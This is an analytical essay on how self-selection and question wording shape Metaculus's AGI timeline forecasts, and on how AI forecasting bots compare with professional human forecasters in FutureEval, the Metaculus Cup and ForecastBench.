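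For *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) obtained Metaculus's forecasts on all yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known by August 2024. The data contain 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 questions, an average of 34 forecasts per person.

That average doesn't show how unequal the activity is. Orr studied a Metaculus tournament in which 39 people made about 400 forecasts of when a wave of COVID-19 would peak. The mean was ten forecasts per person but the median was three, so the 20 least active people made at most 60 forecasts between them, and the other 19 made at least 85% of the total. If activity across the whole site is equally unequal, the typical person in Lehmann's data made about ten forecasts, which is far too few to judge anyone's skill.

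Experts are hard to recruit. For *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024), researchers collected 1,275 estimates on six questions from 442 Metaculus users, fewer than three each on average. They also invited specialists in infectious disease modelling by email. Only one specialist reported taking part, though others may have joined without saying so.

According to Metaculus, about 1,900 people have forecast on the general AI question and about 1,800 on the weakly general one. Nobody has published how many of them have a scored record. By May 2023, 2,052 people had some record on AI from forecasting on the site's resolved yes-or-no AI questions. That is more people than have forecast on either AGI question, but they may not be the same people.

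Anyone with the individual forecasts could count the overlap quickly. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) explains that Metaculus's terms prevent researchers from sharing them, so outsiders have to ask Metaculus. A useful count would also have to account for how much weight each forecast carries. If all 1,900 forecasts are active, the newest 59 carry half the weight, so the published date could mostly reflect newcomers even if most of the forecasters were veterans.

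### How self-selection moves the median

A minority view among informed people can become the majority view on Metaculus if those who hold it are more likely to forecast there. Suppose that, of 1,000 people who know enough about AI to have an opinion, 200 expect AGI early and 800 expect it late. If 40% of the first group and 5% of the second forecast on Metaculus, the crowd contains 80 people who expect AGI early and 40 who expect it late. The first group then makes up two-thirds of the forecasters, and the median forecast on a yes-or-no question comes from that group.

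In general, if a group makes up a share p of informed people and is s times as likely to forecast as everyone else, its share of the crowd is

ps / (ps + 1 − p)

| How many times as likely the early group is to forecast | Its share of the crowd, if p is 20% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 8 | 67% |

On a date question, Metaculus averages the forecasters' curves, so the late group keeps some influence. Suppose each forecaster in the early group gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2035 and each in the late group gives 20%. A fair sample would average 32%, which puts the median after 2035, but the self-selected crowd averages 60%, which puts it before. This gap appears even though everyone has answered honestly, and recruiting ten times as many people in the same way wouldn't narrow it.

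Nobody has measured the ratio, so we don't know whether eight is realistic. A large ratio wouldn't be surprising, because people who think AGI is fifty years away have little reason to visit the question, let alone come back and update their forecasts.

Survey researchers know whom they contacted, so they have some way to check whether the people who responded differ from those who didn't. Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 researchers with papers at two leading AI conferences, and 20% responded. Respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to work at universities and had somewhat less-cited publications, while about nine in ten were men in both groups. The team found no worrying bias. Metaculus has no list of people who saw the AGI question and decided not to forecast.

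AI researchers are also a self-selected group. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and that those who think human-level AI is close are more likely to work on AGI. In one collection of public predictions, people working on AGI gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers. AI Impacts treats this gap as a rough upper limit on the effect of selection, because AGI researchers might also know something the others don't.

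The invented crowd above has the same ambiguity. The early group might forecast more because they are excited about AI or because they have followed it closely. A fair sample would give a better date if the reason is excitement, but a worse one if it is knowledge.

### Other people, other questions

The next table compares the Metaculus median for general AI with the nearest forecasts from other groups.

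| When | Who | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Metaculus | Four tests, including the model car | 2040 |
| October 2022 | Tournament experts | Four similar tests, without the car | 2046 |
| October 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | Four similar tests, without the car | 2060 |
| Spring 2023 | Metaculus | Four tests, including the model car | 2031 |
| October 2023 | AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
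| October 2023 | AI researchers | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| April–May 2026 | Panel of experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| April–May 2026 | Panel of superforecasters | Same | 2047 |
| June 2026 | Metaculus | Four tests, including the model car | 2033 |

The best match is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), for which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months in 2022. The tournament's definition of AGI differed slightly from Metaculus', although 80,000 Hours says they were the same. The criteria in Rose Hadshar's account of the results include the video game Montezuma's Revenge where Metaculus has the model car task.

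On the day the tournament closed, the Metaculus median, which Hadshar also records, was six years earlier than the experts' median and 20 years earlier than the superforecasters'. The tournament's question left out the robot, which should have made its dates earlier, if anything. The gap between the medians is the clearest evidence that the Metaculus date depends on who uses Metaculus. But the samples were small, with at most 24 experts and 34 superforecasters. The tournament's forecasts also weren't independent of Metaculus, since one team's summary cited the site's "solid track record" as a reason for earlier dates.

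The same superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Experts in general said 3%, and the five AI specialists who answered said 9%. Bostrom might take years to be persuaded, so the 1% can't stand in for the chance that a system passes the tests. On the question with the four tests, the superforecasters gave about a 5% chance by 2035. They were far more sceptical than Metaculus users, who that month gave a 10% chance by 2025.

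Changing the question can affect a forecast even more than changing the forecasters. After the tournament, the organisers asked 78 of the superforecasters about AGI again, this time defining it as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. Their median answer was a 13% chance by 2070. When the question defined AGI by the four tests, superforecasters had given a 50% chance by 2060.

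Grace and colleagues' survey of 2,778 published AI researchers shows the effect of wording even more clearly. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every occupation by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the 69-year gap.

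The question format also affected the forecasts. Half of the researchers were given years and estimated the chance that AI would reach a milestone by then. Their answers put a 50% chance of AI being able to do every task 34 years away. The other half were given probabilities and estimated the years, and their answers put the same chance 17 years away. The survey team assigned the formats at random, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

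The Metaculus date from spring 2023 was about 15 years earlier than the researchers' date for AI being able to do every task. But changing only the format moved the researchers' date by 17 years, and the survey's definition was also much stricter than Metaculus's, so the comparison doesn't show that Metaculus users and AI researchers disagree.

The institute's expert panel had a median AGI date of 2050 in spring 2026. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* explains that this date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The Metaculus date has no such condition. The panel's overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when its conditional curve reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The curve is at 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so it reaches 62.5% around 2057. Combining medians like this is rough, but it suggests that the gap with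 Metaculus was about 25 years, rather than the 17 between the headline dates.

We can't tell how much of that gap comes from differences between the two groups of forecasters, because the panel's definition of AGI is much more demanding than Metaculus's. The institute could easily find out by asking its panel the Metaculus question.

The superforecasters' reputation for scepticism may also be out of date. Their median forecast was 14 years later than the experts' in 2022, but three years earlier on the 2026 panel. In 2025 and again in 2026, the panel also rated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at 7 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rating rose by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20.

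Following the same people can reveal a change that comparing separate samples misses. Zhang and colleagues found that the median date for human-level AI was 2058 in a 2016 survey of researchers and 2060 in a 2019 survey of different researchers. Among the 49 people who answered both surveys, it moved from 2062 to 2076, although with so few people this could be due to chance. Metaculus has data going back to 2020 that could be used to follow the same forecasters in this way.

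### Are the forecasters unusually worried about AI?

Metaculus draws many of its readers, contests and staff from communities where many people regard AI as the greatest danger of the century. Its FAQ lists effective altruism as a primary focus area and describes its forecasters as often inspired by altruistic causes. On the one question where the two groups' definitions of AGI nearly match, Metaculus forecasters expected AGI to arrive 20 years earlier than the superforecasters did.

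Opinions about the danger of AI are also so polarised that a crowd's make-up can determine its forecast. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned participants gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. If a crowd had 51 people who gave the first forecast and 49 who gave the second, its median would be 20%. Replacing two of the concerned people with sceptics would lower the median to 0.12%.

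Metaculus' forecasts of catastrophe are surprisingly low. Its median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 1% in late 2025. Among the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as extinction. The figures aren't directly comparable, because "as bad as extinction" covers more than extinction, but they provide no evidence that Metaculus users are more worried than AI researchers.

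Very worried people can be heavily overrepresented among forecasters and still barely raise the median. If one informed person in 20 is very worried about AI, and such people are eight times as likely as the rest to forecast, they make up about 30% of forecasters, six times their share of informed people.

Many people in the AI industry expect AGI soon and look forward to it, so forecasters who expect it soon aren't necessarily afraid of it. There is fairly good evidence that Metaculus forecasters lean towards early dates. The claim that they also lean towards fear rests mostly on where they come from, and their forecasts don't support it.

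### Whether the sceptics have done better

A defender of Metaculus can accept that its crowd leans toward early dates without considering this a fault. People forecast the subjects they follow, whether elections or AI, and a representative sample would add many people who haven't looked into AI. Todd's 2026 review also found that groups with later dates have underestimated the pace of AI progress in recent years.

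The 2022 tournament is some of the best evidence for this reply. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's early questions, 38 of the 172 had known outcomes, including four about AI's performance on difficult tests.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
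| Score reached on QuALITY (a reading test) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters much more so. But the Olympiad result has the selection problem that Dillon allowed for in Metaculus' date questions and that Lehmann calls the surprisingly-early bias. If AI had failed to win gold in 2025, the question would still be open, so at that stage it could only count against forecasts of a later date.

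Lehmann measured the bias in Metaculus' yes-or-no questions. Of the 2,018 questions, 35 resolved early, but including them made events appear about 1.5 percentage points more frequent for the same forecasts, so Lehmann recommends leaving such questions out. Without the Olympiad, the superforecasters gave the actual AI results an average probability of 12% and the experts gave them 30%, so the conclusion still holds.

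Each of the three remaining results favours the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by between 2 to 1 and 3.5 to 1. Their combined ratio is probably much closer to 3 to 1 than to 17 to 1, the approximate product of the three, because the results are not independent. They all reflect the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models.

The same tournament also gives a reason for caution about trusting people who choose to specialise in a subject. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the domain experts $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts did so by more. Climate specialists know more about climate technology than other people, but they presumably chose the field partly because they had hopes for it, and on these questions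 their hopes seem to have affected their forecasts more than their knowledge did.

Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Participants who did well on these questions had no consistent view of the long-term risks. Accuracy about exam scores in 2024 is therefore little help in deciding whose AGI date to believe. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* says there is limited evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to technical subjects like AI or to distant events.

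The Metaculus crowd's 2023 median date for weakly general AI has already passed without the question resolving, so the recent failures of sceptical groups don't mean that the crowd got this question right.

Metaculus could test how much self-selection matters by recalculating the AGI date using only forecasters who built their records on other subjects, such as elections and epidemics, before forecasting on AI. If their date is close to the published one, enthusiasm for AI probably isn't driving the forecast. A result from July 2022 suggests the same, because the site's top forecasters appear to have predicted weakly general AI only about a year later than everyone else did. But the top forecasters also chose to join Metaculus, so a bias shared across the site would affect them too.

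## AI systems as forecasters on Metaculus

In July 2024 Metaculus began running contests for AI programs, usually called bots. Forecasting is an unusually clean test of AI because nobody knows the answers when the bots respond, so the answers can't be in a model's training data.

Metaculus' *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* described four quarterly contests, each with $30,000 in prizes. Five to ten yes-or-no questions would appear every day and stay open for 24 hours. The project has since grown to about $175,000 in prizes a year and been renamed FutureEval. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), it now consists of the contests, a continuous ranking of AI models, and human forecasts for comparison.

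### How a bot takes part

Bots get questions and submit forecasts through Metaculus' API. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the contest that ran from January to April 2026. A new question opened every two hours and closed 90 minutes later. The contest had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, including one on how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

Metaculus ran 65 simple bots itself, all with the same prompt of about 30 lines. Each bot searches the news, then gives a language model the question, its resolution criteria and a summary of the search results. Following the prompt, the model writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be No and one way it could be Yes, and then gives a probability. The bot does this five times and submits a combination of the five answers.

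Outside developers build more elaborate systems. According to its maker, the spring winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several kinds of research at once and takes screenshots of web pages linked in the resolution criteria. Seven of the top ten bots came from hobbyists.

Ten Pro Forecasters answered a third of the same questions. They had three days for each one and could discuss it among themselves, but they worked in private so that bots couldn't copy them. To pick the bots' team, Metaculus took the ten that scored best on the questions the Pros hadn't seen. It then combined each team's forecasts and compared the two results:

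head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the Pros gave an event an 80% chance, the bots gave it 60%, and it happened, the bots would score −29.

### Six comparisons with the Pros

| Season | Shared questions | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | – | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
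| October–December 2024 | 96 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | – | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | 93 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | 99 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | – | −0.3 | – |

The Pros beat the bots every time, but their lead shrank. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots gave on average about 18% less probability than the Pros to what happened. In summer 2026, they gave 0.3% less. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the 2026 gap, which means that two equally good teams would finish at least that far apart about 93.5% of the time.

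There was no trend in the first four seasons. Metaculus's list of reports shows that it titled its report on late 2024 "Bots Are Closing The Gap" and the next one "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots". Each season had fewer than 100 questions, so both headlines may have described noise. The jump between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much less likely to be noise, because it is about four times its standard error.

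The two teams' forecasts also became more alike. The confidence intervals imply that the head-to-head score typically varied by about 42 points from question to question in mid-2025 and by about 18 in spring 2026. Better bots would make the forecasts more alike, but so would Pros using AI, as Metaculus (2026) says some do. The contest therefore compares AI working alone with skilled people who can consult AI.

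In the spring, the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the questions, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each team were equally likely to win each one. The bots nearly caught up in average score because their wins were bigger. Slight overconfidence among the Pros could explain this. If the Pros forecast 95% and the bots forecast 90%, the Pros gain 5 points on the bots when the event happens and lose 69 when it doesn't.

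The best individual forecasters are still human. In spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot. In summer, four Pros did, and bots took four of the top ten places.

Adding more bots doesn't help the way adding more people does. In summer the ten best bots scored −0.3 as a team, while all 274 together scored −12.1. Many of the extra bots were worse forecasters. The bots may also make the same mistakes, since they rely on a handful of language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. By the formula for averaging correlated errors, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that figure above 1.3.

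The 0.77 correlation probably exaggerates how alike the models are. The study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and every forecaster faces the same outcome. Two people who answered 30% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular bias.

### Plain models and custom-built bots

Some reports from 2025 and 2026 seem to contradict these results, mostly because they tested different systems or compared them with different people.

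*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested twelve language models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. Each model received up to 30 news summaries per question and made five forecasts, which Lu combined. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135, and the worst, GPT-4o mini, had 0.274, which is worse than always forecasting 50%. o3's score worsened to 0.199 when Lu asked it to write its forecast as a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the event afterwards.

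Lu writes in the abstract that the best models "ostensibly surpass the human crowd" but do significantly worse than experts. The experts, whom Metaculus had paid, answered some of the same questions as the models, but the crowd's score of 0.149 comes from an earlier study with different questions. A crowd in another study scored 0.121, which is better than o3's score (lower is better).

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* did compare a crowd and models on the same questions. The best model scored 0.161, well behind the crowd's 0.084 (lower is better). But the models saw only each question's title and background, with no news, so this comparison understated their forecasting ability, while Lu's probably overstated it.

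In May 2026, Metaculus combined eleven of its own analyses and concluded that the Pros had won every comparison so far, by a large margin. It didn't publish the spring result until September, so the May report omits almost all of the bots' improvement.

The May report also dismissed several papers claiming that AI already matched the best humans. Most had used backtesting, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened. The outcome may be in the model's training data, or the model may find it on a web page that someone edited later. In one of the papers, a model scored 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions, beating the human crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better), but only after the researchers had recalibrated the model's probabilities and not the crowd's.

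Metaculus' continuous ranking is a narrower test than its contests. It runs well-known models with one fixed prompt on most of the site's open questions and updates their scores as the questions resolve. In May 2026 the best model was close to the community prediction and about 16 points behind the Pros. A straight-line projection of the scores had the models reaching the Pros' level around June 2027.

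The team in the spring contest consisted of the ten best custom-built bots, which may help explain why this gap looks much bigger than the one in that contest. Metaculus had found that good custom software adds 5 to 11 points to a plain model's score, about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves. The best simple bot came second out of 96 in mid-2025, but the best one in spring 2026 came 18th out of 173.

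### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete as individuals for a $5,000 prize pool. The best bot came 25th in the contest that ended before June 2025. A bot from the British start-up Mantic made news in the next contest by coming eighth out of 549. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025) quotes Metaculus' Ben Wilson urging caution, because the contest had only 60 questions and most contestants were amateurs.

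Mantic's bot came fourth that autumn. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Metaculus forecasters then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. On 20 August, with the contest still running, a bot called laertes was first with 661 points, ahead of a human with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville works with Preseen but still thought these standings were closer to exhibition results than to a strict test.

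A high rank in the Cup can mean less than it seems to. One of Metaculus's simple bots finished 33rd out of 1,130 in spring 2026, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. Luck also matters a lot. Only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer, and another leading bot had dropped to about 40th.

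By November, Alexander was writing that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on ordinary questions. He cited the Cup, as reported in a September Economist article, and ForecastBench, a Forecasting Research Institute test.

The ForecastBench result changed within a year. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, with superforecasters still ahead at 0.081. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best came from the company Cassi.

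However, the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, and the institute used a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered later questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that its people had "left the track two years ago". The company has an obvious interest in the result, but the institute has acknowledged the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

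Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Metaculus, and the bots can see the current price or crowd forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any forecaster had improved on the price or forecast they were given. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse, and none, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, clearly did better. A tie between machines and experts on these questions may mostly mean that neither adds much to the crowd's forecast.

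FutureEval avoids both problems, because the Pros answer new questions every season and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. It is the best single guide to how bots compared with Pros in December 2026. A team of the best bots was as accurate as a team of Pros on questions that resolve within a few months, though the best individual Pros were probably still a little ahead of the best individual bots. The evidence supports Alexander's "equal" well, but supports his "beat" only for some contests. The autumn Cup won't settle the question soon, since it runs until 1 January 2027.

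### Bots and the community prediction

Metaculus leaves bots out of the community prediction by default. In September 2025, a developer on its software project, lsabor (2025), proposed including them by default on new questions. A colleague approved the code but wanted the product team's agreement first. The proposal didn't apply to existing questions, so the community predictions for both AGI dates would still have excluded bots.

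The choice matters more than it would on a site that weighted all forecasters equally, because Metaculus gives the newest forecasts the most weight and bots can update at any hour. If 274 bots updated after everyone else on a question with 1,900 human forecasts, they would have about 96% of the weight, but the published number would still look like the opinion of a large crowd.

AI systems can also affect the community prediction through people who ask a chatbot for a forecast and submit its answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, from May 2026, looked for signs of this in 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. For each question, it compared the community prediction just before that month with the first one after 1 February 2023, and checked whether the prediction had moved towards the forecasts of three language models.

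The crowd's forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts, with a weak correlation of 0.20. But the actual outcomes also lay in that direction, so people could have changed their forecasts because of the news. After the study controlled for movement towards the actual outcome, the remaining effect was 0.023, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An effect of that size would move the crowd by just over one percentage point if a model's forecast was 50 points above the crowd's.

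The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small, and would have needed about 500 questions to do so reliably. Its timing is a bigger limitation, because in February 2023, barely two months after ChatGPT's release, few forecasters could have built a habit of consulting it. The study also looked for the influence of three models from 2024 or later, which nobody could have used at the time. Its result is reassuring about early 2023 but is almost no evidence about 2026, when, according to de Neufville, top forecasters routinely use AI for research.

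Consulting a chatbot doesn't necessarily make the crowd's forecasts worse. In one experiment with 991 people that Metaculus cites, an AI assistant made forecasts 24–28% more accurate. The risk is that forecasters who rely on the same AI may all make the same errors. Because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, a few dozen people who had all asked the same chatbot could largely determine the crowd's predicted date for general AI.

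### What remains for the site

AI systems can now produce forecasts without a crowd. Astral Codex Ten used a system from the company FutureSearch to estimate the probability that the rate of colds and similar infections in the US would halve by 2040. The system gave 7%, took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. On a question like this, there is little reason to wait for a few dozen volunteers unless they have information the AI systems lack.

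Nobody will know for 14 years whether 7% was a good forecast. Until then, readers have reason to trust it only if the same system has done well on questions that somebody wrote in advance and settled fairly. The companies can't easily supply that evidence themselves. Astral Codex Ten also describes meeting a founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi. That is impressive, but an outsider can check a public ranking on shared questions much more easily.

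Writing those questions is still difficult. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 contest, even though its staff write questions professionally. Software can handle the easier questions, which an official number will settle, but not a question such as whether a chatbot has passed a Loebner-type Turing test. In a series called MiniBench, which Turan described in 2025, Metaculus automatically creates and resolves about 60 questions every two weeks from public data such as economic statistics and Google searches.

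Researchers already use Metaculus to keep records of AI forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) puts forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch beside those of political scientists and the Metaculus community, and takes the questions' resolution dates from Metaculus. The AI and human forecasts share the same questions and resolutions.

Metaculus could keep that role even if its crowd fell behind the bots, but volunteers would need a reason to stay. Many come to compete and improve, and the top of the leaderboard is getting harder to reach. If they left, the bots would also be worse off, at least on tests such as ForecastBench that give them the crowd's forecast as a starting point.

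This does not yet make machines a better source for AGI dates, because the questions in the spring contest all resolved within about five months. According to Alexander, the leading human and machine forecasters both underestimated AI in summer 2026, giving only a 5% chance that it would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, shortly before it did.

AI models also have more trouble than people building a long track record. Someone who joined Metaculus in 2016 can point to forecasts made ten years ago, but a model released this year will probably be out of use by the time its ten-year forecasts resolve. Testing a model on old questions doesn't solve the problem, because its training data already includes the outcomes. Metaculus cites a study in which researchers told models to forecast as if the outcomes were unknown, and the resulting Brier scores were off by 52%.
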